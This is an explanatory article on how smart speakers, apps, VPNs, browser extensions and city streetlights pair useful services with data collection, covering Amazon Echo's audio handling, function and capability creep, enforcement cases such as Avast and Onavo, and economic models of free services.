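# AI products whose useful functions hide data collection

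## What an AI product senses, stores and sends

Smart speakers, camera doorbells, AI glasses and phone assistants combine a service with sensors, an internet connection and a company's computers. A speaker that sets kitchen timers also puts microphones in the kitchen, and the company behind it can keep some of what they pick up. A bundled product is one that combines a useful service with sensing or data collection that can serve other purposes. People disagree about whether the service is a cover for the collection, a fair exchange for it, or something else. A single request to a smart speaker illustrates most of what these devices do.

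### One request to a smart speaker

Amazon Echo is a line of smart speakers and displays that run Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe the route a request takes when someone asks an Echo a question, such as what the weather is. The FAQs are Amazon's account of its own product, so they are good evidence of what it admits to collecting and weaker evidence of what it does not collect.

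An Amazon Echo's microphones are on before anyone speaks. A small program on the device, the wake-word detector, compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of "Alexa" or another chosen word. By default, the device doesn't store or send audio until the detector finds a match. Owners can also set some Echo models to react to breaking glass, a smoke alarm, snoring or coughing, which the device recognizes through the same pattern matching.

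A match starts an upload that includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word, so the device must always hold at least that much audio in memory. The name "Alex" or a voice on television can also trigger a match, which Amazon calls a false wake. Amazon's cloud servers check for the word again and end the stream if they do not find it, but by then a piece of private conversation has already left the house. Some of this audio remains in storage, since Amazon tells customers that they can find and delete false-wake recordings in their account history.

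Recordings of this kind led to a seven-year lawsuit over Google Assistant. A federal judge in California approved a settlement on 13 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims (Rijo, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google", and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that they also accused Google of using the conversations to target advertising. Google denies wrongdoing, and the parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

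Amazon holds the audio once the device uploads it. Three Echo models used to let users avoid this by processing speech on the device, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon would withdraw the option from 28 March 2025. Some Echo devices can still switch on a lamp without an internet connection, but they upload the recording when the connection returns.

In the cloud, software transcribes the speech and a model identifies the request. The model can use any other data Amazon holds for the account, including past orders, music, calendars and emails. Amazon may also send the content of a request to the outside developer of a "skill", an app for Alexa. Developers can get the transcript but not the recording. With Alexa+, the newer and more conversational version of the assistant, they may get more than the request. Amazon gives the example of telling a music service about a customer's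 earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches so that it can build a holiday playlist. Deleting the recording at Amazon does not delete what the developer has received.

After the speaker reads out the forecast, the recording and transcript stay on Amazon's computers. Customers can delete them, or have Amazon do so automatically after 3 or 18 months. They can also tell Amazon not to save recordings, but it still keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. Even after a deletion, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company may keep records of the actions Alexa took and the products a customer searched for, copies of data with the customer's identity removed, and any system it has already trained on the data.

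The US government has alleged that Amazon did not always meet even these terms. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes a 2023 settlement of a complaint that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete data when users asked.

The Amazon account holder also has access and can play back what other people asked the device. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice assistants, makes this point and reports that every participant was unsure who could access their data. A dinner guest is in a worse position than any of them. The guest is a bystander, someone a product senses who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms.

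Amazon's staff may also hear the request. Reviewers check what Amazon calls an "extremely small sample" of interactions to catch mistakes, such as Alexa hearing a question about Austin as one about Boston. MacRumors' *Thousands of Amazon Employees Listen to Alexa Requests for Improvement Purposes* (2019) cites a Bloomberg report that the reviewers number in the thousands. The two descriptions are compatible because Alexa receives so many requests that even a tiny share is a large number.

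Amazon uses Alexa interactions to train its machine-learning models and may use them to improve other products, such as its shopping search. It also says that someone who orders paper towels by voice might then get advertisements for cleaning products. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Cui and colleagues, 2022), which measured these practices from outside Amazon, found that the company inferred users' interests from what they said to the speaker and targeted advertisements accordingly. Other companies offered up to 30 times as much in automated auctions for advertising space after such interactions, though that figure predates Alexa+. Customers can now turn off interest-based advertising from Amazon on Alexa. They can also tell outside developers not to target them, but developers still receive an advertising identifier for purposes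 such as fraud detection.

### The parts that make a product easy to extend

All of this requires only a microphone and a connection, but current products have many more sensors. When Amazon announced four new Echo devices in 2025, it described a sensor system that uses audio, ultrasound, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi radar and, on the models with screens, a 13-megapixel camera. The system also uses the changes that a moving body causes in ordinary Wi-Fi signals. The advertised benefits are modest, such as a warning that the garage door is unlocked after ten at night.

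Radios let a product collect data from other devices. The new Echo displays contain a hub for Zigbee, Matter and Thread, three standards for connecting household devices. Once a thermostat is connected, Amazon may receive its setting even when someone turns the dial by hand. The companion app on the owner's phone may also request access to contacts, location, Bluetooth and the camera, and on some phones permission to run in the background at all times.

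The cloud account links these streams to one customer and can also link them to a face. Owners of some Echo models with cameras can create a "visual ID", for which Amazon computes a faceprint, a list of numbers derived from a face and used to recognise it again.

Remote updates matter most, because they let the maker change what all the other parts do after the sale. In November 2021, fourth-generation Echo speakers became able to detect whether a room is occupied, according to Telangana Today's *Newer Echo devices get motion detection capabilities* (2021). The speaker emits ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and the microphones pick up signs of movement. The software uses the loudspeaker meant for music and the microphones meant for speech, so nobody had to install a motion sensor.

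### Terms for what a product can do

A product's advertised purpose is what its maker tells buyers it is for. A camera doorbell, for example, is sold for seeing who is at the door. An affordance is an action the product makes possible for a given actor, whether or not anyone intends or advertises it. The same doorbell lets its owner note when the neighbour opposite leaves for work. A latent capability is something the installed hardware or software can do that the maker has not enabled or disclosed, or that nobody uses yet, such as FM reception in a phone whose maker never enabled its radio chip.

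Secondary use is the use of data for something other than the service for which it was collected. A pharmacy makes secondary use of a phone number if it collects the number to tell a customer when a prescription is ready, then uses it to send advertisements for vitamins. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005), the legal scholar Daniel Solove treated secondary use as a separate category of privacy harm. Under the purpose limitation rule in European data-protection law, an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, though it is often unclear what counts as incompatible.

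Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the original purpose. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. This definition captures why people argue about function creep, because each step looks like more of the same until the system is doing a different job. *Change as a trace of dominant norms* (Kornweitz) gives the example of an employer that installs a system to control who enters its grounds and later uses it to track attendance. The employer can do this without changing the card readers, because it is using the same records for a new purpose.

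Capability creep is growth in what a product can do after people have adopted it, whether or not its use changes. The Echo's ultrasound is an example. Amazon's *What Is Ultrasound Motion Detection?*, a help page for British customers, states that the speakers emit no ultrasound until the owner turns on a feature that needs it, so the ability to detect motion can go unused. On the American site, Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?* says that a feature may be on "by default or your action", and Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8* confirms that the 2025 displays use presence detection by default to adjust what is on the screen. The pages cover different countries and models, so they do not show that Amazon changed its policy, but they do show that a default setting can determine whether a capability is used.

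The distinction matters when writing rules, because a ban on new uses would not cover the ultrasound update, and a rule requiring approval for software updates would not cover the attendance records.

### Five ways a benign function can hide collection

The clearest case is a product built as a cover for collecting data. For example, a developer might write a free torch app to copy people's contact lists, and include a working torch only so that people will install it.

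More often the company does provide the service it sells but conceals a second use of the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the cases over Amazon's Alexa and its home-camera company, Ring, to warn companies against secretly feeding customers' data to their algorithms. The agency noted that children's recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. A parent who bought an Alexa speaker for bedtime stories would have had no reason to think it was collecting training data.

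A maker can also leave a sensor out of a product's specifications. In February 2019 Google told owners of Nest Secure, a home alarm system, that they could now use it to talk to Google Assistant, which was how they learned that it contained a microphone. *Google Admits 'Error' After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users* (Meyer, 2019) quotes the company as saying that the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and that leaving it out of the specifications was an error. Google added that the microphone had never been on and was meant for future features such as detecting broken glass. That may well be true, but people still had a microphone in their homes that could be turned on later, and buyers could not have told from the specifications whether Google had omitted it by mistake or to deceive them.

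A product bought for a harmless purpose can also be capable of collecting other data. In 2016 San Diego approved new energy-efficient streetlights with sensors to record temperature and the movement of people and cars for city planning. The sensors could also capture video, which the planners didn't need, and Courthouse News reports that police used it to investigate crimes without the public knowing. The controversy led to a 2022 law requiring public review of surveillance technology, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Under the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), the city must state the authorised uses of each covered technology and list each year the software updates and hardware upgrades that expanded or reduced what it can do. The city therefore tracks function creep (new uses) separately from capability creep (new technical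 abilities), although the 2024 amendments also exempted many databases and the security cameras on city buildings.

Finally, in later reuse, an organisation collects data openly for a good reason and someone afterwards finds another purpose for it, which the collectors need not have planned. During the Second World War, the US government used census data, gathered to apportion seats in Congress, to locate people of Japanese descent for internment.

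Only the purpose-built cover and the concealed second use require an intent to mislead. A sensor may go undisclosed because of a lie or a clerical mistake. General platforms and later reuse need no bad intent at the time of purchase, though people may well hide the new use once it starts, as happened in San Diego. Intent can also lie with policymakers. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, asked whether European Union policy on connected devices itself amounted to planned creep.

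### Four views, and the facts that divide them

Some critics see the useful function as a cover for a company that wants the data and uses the timer to get a microphone into the kitchen. Others think that uses expand without anyone planning it, because stored data and capable hardware attract new users. A third group considers giving up data for a service people like a fair exchange, and would regulate only what companies do with the data. A fourth group sets intentions aside and judges a product by its total affordances, meaning everything it lets its user, its maker, third parties and the state do, including what its parts allow in combination.

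These positions differ partly on values and partly on facts. One factual question is how much data the service needs. If a speaker works nearly as well while sending far less data, something must explain the extra collection, and a hidden motive is one possible explanation. A second question is whether buyers know what a product can sense, since it is hard to call an exchange of data for a service fair when buyers don't know what they are giving up. A third is whether products often gain surveillance functions after sale. If they do, even a well-informed buyer's knowledge goes out of date, which supports the view that collection expands without a plan and weakens the view that buyers agree to a fair exchange at the time of purchase.

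Regulating only how companies use data may not be enough, because AI models can infer new things from data already in storage. A company might learn something sensitive from old recordings that nobody considered sensitive when they were made, and a regulator would have to notice the new inference to stop it. Judging a product by everything it can do is also difficult, because an evaluator can't easily find out what that includes when much of the relevant software runs on the maker's computers and future updates do not exist yet.

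## The view that the useful function is a cover for collection

Some critics who call the useful function a cover mean that the company built the product to get the data. Others make the milder claim that the company wants to provide the service but chooses the price, sensors and default settings according to the income it expects from data. The evidence for the milder claim is much better, though the stronger one is true of a few products.

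### The argument from the business model

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, set out the best-known version of this view in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her argument starts with Google's early years. A search engine needs some data about its users to work well. For example, if most people who search for "jaguar" click on results about the car, it can list those first. Google's logs held far more data than it needed for this. In the early 2000s, when investors were pressing the company to make money, it found that the extra data could help predict which advertisements a person would click.

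Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data companies collect beyond what they need to improve their services. Advertisers pay for predictions based on this data, so in her account they are the real customers and the users are a source of raw material. Better predictions require more data and more kinds of it, which gives companies a reason to use helpful devices to extend collection from the web into homes, cars and bodies.

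If Zuboff is right, companies should collect more than their services need and resist designs that would let them collect less. Amazon's withdrawal of on-device speech processing in 2025 fits that prediction, but Amazon's explanation, that its new AI features need the cloud, is also plausible. Extra collection often has both a technical and a commercial explanation, and an outsider can't easily tell which one motivated the company.

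Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has made a related criticism of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, she argues that companies market agents as helpful assistants, but an agent arranging an evening out needs the user's calendar, browser, payment details and private messages. Encryption protects a message while it travels between phones, but an agent with deep access to the phone can read the message before encryption or after decryption. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* explains that encryption then no longer keeps the message private. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker calls such access "an attack vector", a way in for hackers.

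Her argument is about access and security, and it doesn't show that anyone builds agents in order to read messages. Agents are a hard case for the cover view. The usual sign of a pretext is that a product collects data its service doesn't need, as when a torch app collects its user's location. An agent could use nearly anything on the phone, so that sign disappears.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, raise the same suspicion about chatbots. They point out that OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user had opted out of training, and that Anthropic kept conversations attached to feedback for up to ten years. They also describe popular features such as voice mode and image generation as "data collection honeypots". A company can learn little from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer it rates, but it may not need to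 keep the entire conversation for a decade, and users may not expect a thumbs-down to override their privacy setting.

### How advertising turns an app into a data source

Developers of free apps usually add a software library from an advertising company rather than sell advertising space themselves. The library fetches and displays advertisements, which earn the developer money. It runs inside the app and shares its permissions, so if a user lets a weather app read the phone's location, the advertising library can usually read it too.

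The library also reads the phone's advertising identifier, a string of characters that the operating system supplies so companies can recognise the same phone in different apps. Users can reset or withhold it, and since 2021 Apple has made apps ask before they use it for tracking. When the app has ad space to fill, the library sends the identifier to an advertising exchange, along with details such as the app's name and the phone's model, internet address and often coordinates.

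The exchange then holds an auction that lasts a fraction of a second. It copies these details into a message called a bid request and sends it to many potential bidders, so that each can decide how much to bid to show this person an advertisement. The winner shows its advertisement, but the losers have also received the bid request. Contracts may forbid them to keep it, but nothing technical stops them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that such auctions broadcast the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day.

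Data brokers collect these records and use the identifier to link them. If a phone spends its nights at one address and its working days at another, the linked records probably reveal its owner's name, even though no single record contained it. In 2024 the FTC accused one broker, Mobilewalla, of keeping data from auctions it had not won. The agency said that over two and a half years the company gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations, from auctions and other sources. Brokers sell such data to marketers, investors and government agencies, among others.

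Websites, including those of AI companies, carry similar trackers. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that trackers on the home page of the AI search company Perplexity gave Meta and Google access to people's conversations with it.

This arrangement complicates the question of motive, because a developer may only want to earn money from advertisements and have no interest in where users are. The advertising company wants the location, and the useful function gives the company a way to get it, whatever the developer intended.

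### Products that promised one thing and collected another

Brightest Flashlight Free was an Android app that used the phone as a torch, and people downloaded it tens of millions of times. Its privacy policy said that the developer, Goldenshores Technologies, might use some of their information. According to the FTC, the policy didn't disclose that the app sent their precise location and a unique device identifier to advertising networks and other third parties. The app offered buttons marked "Accept" and "Refuse", but it began sending data before the user could press either. A settlement announced in December 2013 imposed no fine, but it required Goldenshores to delete the data and, in future, get express consent at the moment of collecting a location.

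Onavo Protect was a free virtual private network (VPN) app from a company that Facebook bought in 2013. A VPN encrypts a phone's traffic and sends it through the provider's servers, which hides it from the local network but lets the provider see it. The app-store listings promised to keep users' data safe. ACCC's *$20m penalty for Meta companies*, a notice from Australia's consumer regulator, reports that Onavo and another subsidiary, Facebook Israel, gave Facebook anonymised and aggregated data for market research on which apps people opened and how long they spent in each. Slides that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Facebook used Onavo figures to track WhatsApp's growth before buying it.

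Australia's Federal Court ordered the two subsidiaries to pay A$10 million each for conduct liable to mislead. It dismissed the case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, after settlement talks. In ChannelNews' *Meta Fined $20 Million Over Data Protection*, Meta replied that the regulator had accepted that the listings were not deliberately misleading, that the terms of service disclosed the practice, and that the VPN worked.

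Avast, which makes antivirus software, told customers that its browser extensions would block "annoying tracking cookies" and that its desktop program would "shield your privacy". The FTC alleged that from 2014 to 2020 its subsidiary Jumpshot sold customers' browsing records to more than 100 other companies. The records could include every site visited, with exact times and a persistent identifier for each browser. Some of Jumpshot's products let buyers follow a specific user, although Avast said that an algorithm had removed people's identities. One contract gave the advertising group Omnicom every click from half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries, and allowed it to match individual customers with data brokers' records. The Record reports that Jumpshot advertised data from more than 100 million people. Under a 2024 settlement, Avast had to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing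 data from its own products for advertising, and delete any algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from the data.

In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension, was copying its users' conversations with AI chatbots. Extensions add features to a browser and can often read the pages a person visits. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude or one of six other assistants, Urban VPN inserted a script written for that site. The script replaced the browser's standard functions for sending and receiving data with its own, so every prompt and answer passed through the extension's code before appearing on the screen. The extension then compressed the text and sent it to its developer's servers.

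The copying continued when the VPN was off. The store page also advertised "AI protection", which warned people who were about to type an email address or phone number into a chatbot. Turning that feature off did not stop the copying either. The policy allowed the company to share browsing data, which included the chats, with its affiliate BiScience, a data broker. Koi found the same code in other extensions from the same publisher, including an ad blocker, with more than eight million installations in all.

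The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that all four products disappeared from the Chrome and Edge stores before the end of December. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Google or the publisher removed them from the Chrome store. *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a Californian has since sued the publisher, Urban Cyber Security, in a proposed class action registered on 3 December 2026. The company denies collecting chats covertly. It is not publicly known how much data it passed on or on what terms, and the figure of eight million installations is not a count of the people whose chats it copied.

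Others have used the same method. The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing* (2026) describes two extensions that imitated a legitimate AI sidebar and had 900,000 users between them. They asked permission to collect anonymous statistics but took whole conversations every 30 minutes. Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) covers two more extensions, with about 90,000 users, that blocked ads as advertised but also recorded chats.

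Many of these products promised privacy or security because people give such tools access that they would refuse to give a game. A VPN has to handle its users' traffic, and an antivirus program has to inspect what reaches the computer. Concern about surveillance also leads people to look for these tools.

### Products built as covers from the start

The clearest example of a product made for collection is ANOM, an encrypted phone that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) secretly ran. Criminals had been buying modified phones that could do little except exchange encrypted messages. After the authorities shut down one supplier in 2018, the FBI recruited someone who was developing a successor and had them distribute it through criminal contacts. Each ANOM phone encrypted its messages as promised, but also attached a key that let investigators read a copy. By June 2021, when the police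 revealed the operation, they had collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 devices in more than 100 countries and made more than 800 arrests.

ANOM's users paid for their phones, so charging for a product doesn't rule out a hidden purpose. The messaging had to work, because criminals would have stopped using a phone that lost their messages. Meta's point that Onavo's VPN worked is therefore weak evidence about why the company offered it.

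The case of ToTok, a free calling app, is less certain. It became popular in the United Arab Emirates, where the authorities blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that, according to American officials, the Emirati government used it to track people's conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, and its makers denied the accusation. The security researcher Patrick Wardle examined the app for the newspaper and found no hidden hacking tools. It asked for access to the microphone, camera, contacts and location, as an ordinary calling app might, and sent the data to the company's servers, as many such apps do. If the officials were right, the app needed no unusual features for spying, and only the people who ran it had evidence of its purpose.

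### When it pays to give a service away

Most companies have a simpler motive than a spy agency does. Income from data can lead a company to charge nothing for its product. Suppose a VPN costs $1 a year per user to run, and would attract 50,000 customers at $10 a year or a million if it were free. A broker offers $2 a year for each user's browsing history. The company would make $1 million a year by giving the VPN away and selling the histories, compared with $550,000 if it charged $10 and sold them too.

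| Plan (invented figures) | Users | Income per user | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge $10, sell no data | 50,000 | $10 | $450,000 |
| Charge $10 and sell data | 50,000 | $12 | $550,000 |
| Charge nothing and sell data | 1,000,000 | $2 | $1,000,000 |

The free version is the most profitable because it brings in twenty times as many people whose data can be sold. With these figures, it makes more than either paid plan whenever the data sells for more than about $1.53 per user. A torch app costs almost nothing per user to run, so its threshold would be about 53 cents if the other figures stayed the same.

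The example also shows why a company might keep quiet. If a plain warning on the download page would drive away three in ten users, the free version's profit would fall to $700,000, so silence is worth $300,000 a year. But a company that discloses its data collection makes the same basic calculation, and a free service is not in itself a sign of deceit. Data can also improve the product. *Data Acquisition and Digital Privacy* (Chen, 2025) models a company whose data collection brings it revenue, gives its customers some benefit and reduces their privacy, so the overall effect on customers depends on how large each of these is.

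### Tying a service to consent for pooled data

A large company can gain from data it never sells. The economists Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla studied what they call privacy-policy tying, in which a company provides a service only to people who let it combine their data from all its services. Their paper *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World* (2020) discusses the strategy's logic and effects, and *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying* (2024) gives a formal model.

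The model begins with a company that dominates a market where data is valuable, such as search advertising. The company enters a second market that generates a lot of data about the same people, such as fitness trackers. It sells the trackers below cost and requires buyers to let it pool their data. Rival tracker makers can't match the price, so the company takes over the market and becomes the only one with the data. That strengthens its position in search and removes a threat, because a successful tracker maker could have used its data to enter the search market. Consumers get cheap trackers but lose the competition that might have given them a better or cheaper service in the first market. Compass Lexecon's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020), an interview with Padilla published by the consultancy where he works, says that consumers are typically worse off.

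Suppose the browsing histories in the invented example are worth only 80 cents each to a broker. An independent company would not give the VPN to a million people, because it would lose $200,000 a year. But a search company that earns $50 million a year from its dominant position would still gain overall if the data raised its chance of keeping that income by more than 0.4 percentage points.

This is the best economic support for the cover view, because the service really is a means of getting data. However, the company doesn't need to deceive anyone to gain. It can state its terms openly, because buyers like the low price and no single buyer's refusal would keep the market competitive. The result also depends on a company that already dominates one market and on customers who use both services, among other starting conditions, so it doesn't apply to a small developer with a torch app. *Does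 Envelopment Call for Regulation?*, a working paper that examines the argument, stresses that Condorelli and Padilla analyse one specific model of how a dominant company keeps rivals out.

Padilla's preferred remedy is data unbundling, which would let people use a service without agreeing to pool their data. The European Commission imposed a similar condition when it approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in 2020, requiring Google to keep European users' health data from the devices separate from its advertising business for ten years.

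### Exposure, intent and small print

The cases above are a poor guide to how common such products are, because people learn of them only when somebody investigates. A journalist had exposed Jumpshot before the FTC acted, according to 404 Media's *FTC Fines Avast $16.5 Million For Selling Browsing Data Harvested by Antivirus*. Koi, which sells a service for detecting risky extensions, searched for those able to read AI chats and examined the results. Neither method gives a rate for free apps in general. There is also a bias toward undercounting, because outsiders cannot inspect how a company reuses chats on its own servers. They could catch Urban VPN because its copying code ran on users' own computers.

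Intent is harder to establish than collection. Urban VPN had existed for years before an update in July 2025 added the copying of AI chats, so that cannot have been its original purpose. However, The Hacker News reports that its owner, BiScience, had already drawn criticism for harvesting browsing histories. John Tuckner, a researcher at the security company Secure Annex, expects more developers to add ready-made collection code from marketing companies once they want to earn money from an extension. In such cases, the motive to collect data arises after the service is built. *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that in July 2026 investigators found code for collecting browsing history in a tool with 1.6 million installations. The code was switched off, and they found no evidence that any data had left users' computers. The developer could have been planning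 to collect data or could have abandoned an experiment. Internal documents, such as those from Ring and Meta, are better evidence of motive than code is, but outsiders rarely get them.

Lawsuits could bring such documents out, but only if they survive the opening stage. In September 2026 a judge threw out two suits over LinkedIn's scanning of the extensions in visitors' browsers because the plaintiffs had not shown that their own extensions revealed anything private, according to McKay's *LinkedIn Gets 'Browsergate' Proposed Class Actions Thrown Out* (2026). A claim that Google's Gemini assistant tracked private messages failed partly because the plaintiffs could not specify what data Google had accessed, though they were allowed to try again (Law360, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). Plaintiffs in that position cannot provide that detail because the company holds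 the records that would show what it took. The dismissals did not establish whether the accusations were true. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) describes a new and also unproven complaint that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company full page addresses after users had switched off its access to their history.

A company can also answer that it told people about the collection. Urban VPN's set-up screen mentioned processing "ChatAI communication", supposedly to protect the user, and its privacy policy listed marketing analytics as a purpose for disclosing prompts. People who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw that screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) places the case in a "growing grey area" of collection that companies technically disclose but most people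 would never knowingly accept.

Courts and regulators have treated such disclosures inconsistently. In 2018 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Facebook's tracking of people on health websites, because they had agreed to terms that described the practice. Onavo's terms also mentioned its data sharing, yet the Australian court penalised the companies for what the store listings left out. The FTC took a similar position in 2009 against the retailer Sears, which disclosed only deep in a licence agreement that its software recorded nearly everything customers did online. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports a ruling that the screens of xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, though that dispute was about where a user could sue.

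The claim that a useful function is a cover for data collection is weakest when the product discloses the collection prominently. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, has a browser extension with about a million users. The extension began recording AI chats in May 2025, and in January 2026, The Hacker News reports, it added a full pop-up stating that it collects what people enter into AI tools. It gathers the same kind of data as Urban VPN did, by some of the same technical means. Because the collection is now disclosed, anyone who objects to it can't call it secret and has to argue that the exchange itself is bad.

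## The view that uses expand without anyone planning it

Urban VPN had existed for years before its owner began copying AI chats, so a company can acquire a motive to collect data long after it builds a product. Critics of function creep think this is the usual order of events. They argue that nobody has to lie at the start, because someone installs capable equipment for a good reason and other people later find uses for it that the buyers never discussed.

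Koops, a Dutch law professor, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He points out that the term is a criticism as well as a description. People who use it want a debate that never took place because the changes came in small steps. Defenders of the system can reply that it still does its original job.

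Koops connects function creep with several older ideas. One is the ratchet effect, in which a power is easy to extend and hard to cut back. Another is reverse adaptation, in which people change their aims to suit the tools they already have. For example, a police force with street cameras might start to prioritise the crimes that cameras can help it solve.

### Why the next use comes easily

If a police force wants cameras at 3,000 junctions, it has to ask for millions of dollars, and elected officials will want to know what the cameras are for. But if the transport department has already installed them to count cars, a detective needs only a copy of a file, and nobody votes on it. Surveillance equipment is expensive enough that buying it forces a public discussion, but people who use it later can skip that discussion.

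Stored data is even easier to reuse than cameras. In a passage quoted in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015), the media scholar Mark Andrejevic cites an expert who says that tools for predicting which customers will switch phone companies can also help find terrorists. Andrejevic concludes that reuse is "all but irresistible".

Equipment and data also pass to people with different aims. A traffic engineer may not care who is driving a car, but a detective does, and a company that buys the engineer's supplier might too.

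Emergencies give officials a reason to extend a power that they once called exceptional. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes a Swedish example in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In the early 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not safely deport. The measure usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending it to Swedish citizens and refused. The politics changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, and in 2007 Sweden gave its security service wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government argued that these were no great departure because the 1970s law already existed. The committee's refusal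 in the 1980s suggests that an emergency is not enough by itself, because officials must also decide that it justifies the change.

Governments can also weaken the limits on a system while its official purpose stays the same, which Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback. In 2008 Sweden let its signals-intelligence agency collect data from cables that cross the border. After a public outcry, the government barred the police and the security service from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them direct collection on condition that they received no intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 it dropped the condition as impractical, though it still forbade them to use the material in criminal investigations. Such changes are technical and attract little attention, so they may matter more than they appear to.

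### Whether technology or people drive the spread

Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) argue in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that a new use takes work, and they illustrate this with the Danish police's DNA database. Accounts of unplanned expansion can make it sound as if surveillance spreads by itself. The sociologist David Lyon has warned against technological determinism, the idea that a technology has a logic of its own to which society must adapt.

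Denmark set up its DNA database in 2000 to investigate murder, sexual assault, arson and a few other serious crimes. That autumn, the police on the island of Bornholm wanted to stop a wave of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could extract a DNA profile from saliva on the cigarette ends and drinks bottles that burglars often left behind. The law barred the police from registering known burglars but let them store unidentified profiles from any crime scene. Officers therefore submitted profiles from burglaries and compared suspects' blood samples with them. One early match led to a man who faced 44 counts of burglary and theft.

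Other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than profiles of all other types combined. In 2005 the Danish parliament changed the law so that the police could register burglars too, approving a practice that one local force had invented five years earlier.

This became possible only when the Bornholm police combined the laboratory technique with a loophole. Bøge and Lauritsen also describe an expansion that stalled. European Union countries planned to link their DNA databases by August 2011, but incompatible software, differences between the profiles and a lack of political majorities in some countries delayed the work. Five years after the deadline, the network only partly worked.

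Bøge and Lauritsen draw on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a technology stops spreading when nobody takes it up. Latour also thought that objects influence what people do, as a speed bump changes how they drive. The two sides of the debate are therefore closer than they seem, because equipment affects how much effort a new use takes and people decide whether to make that effort. Dahl and Sætnan add that people's sense of what is acceptable shifts once surveillance is in place, which lowers the effort further.

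### What San Diego bought

The records on San Diego's streetlights are detailed enough to check who planned what. In September 2016 the city's Environmental Services Department proposed a deal with Current, a unit of General Electric (GE). According to the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016), the city would borrow $30,273,755 from another GE company and replace about 14,000 streetlights with LEDs that staff could control remotely. The department expected to save $2.4 million a year on electricity and to repay the loan over 13 years from those savings and from rebates. Its summary for the council did not mention cameras.

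The draft contract in the same packet described a streetlight-mounted sensor node that "can see, hear and feel". Each node could produce two high-definition video feeds "for human consumption" and two low-resolution feeds for software to analyse. It also had microphones, a 512-gigabyte drive and sensors for temperature, pressure, humidity and vibration. Software on the node could count vehicles and pedestrians. GE specified "No externally visible cameras". A node could watch the pavement behind its pole, the road in front and, on a narrow street, perhaps the opposite pavement, according to Buildings' *San Diego broadly deploys cameras and sensors on LED street light poles*.

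The city's planners wanted records such as a vehicle's speed and direction, or whether a parking space was free. Each node calculated these from its sensor data and sent them to the cloud, while the video stayed on its drive for about five days, until new video replaced it. But the contract also offered a "Situational Awareness" service that let city officials retrieve photos and video. A price sheet near the end of the packet priced 3,220 nodes at $7.9 million before tax. It also listed gunshot detection and "Surveillance", which used software from the company Genetec, but gave no amounts for either.

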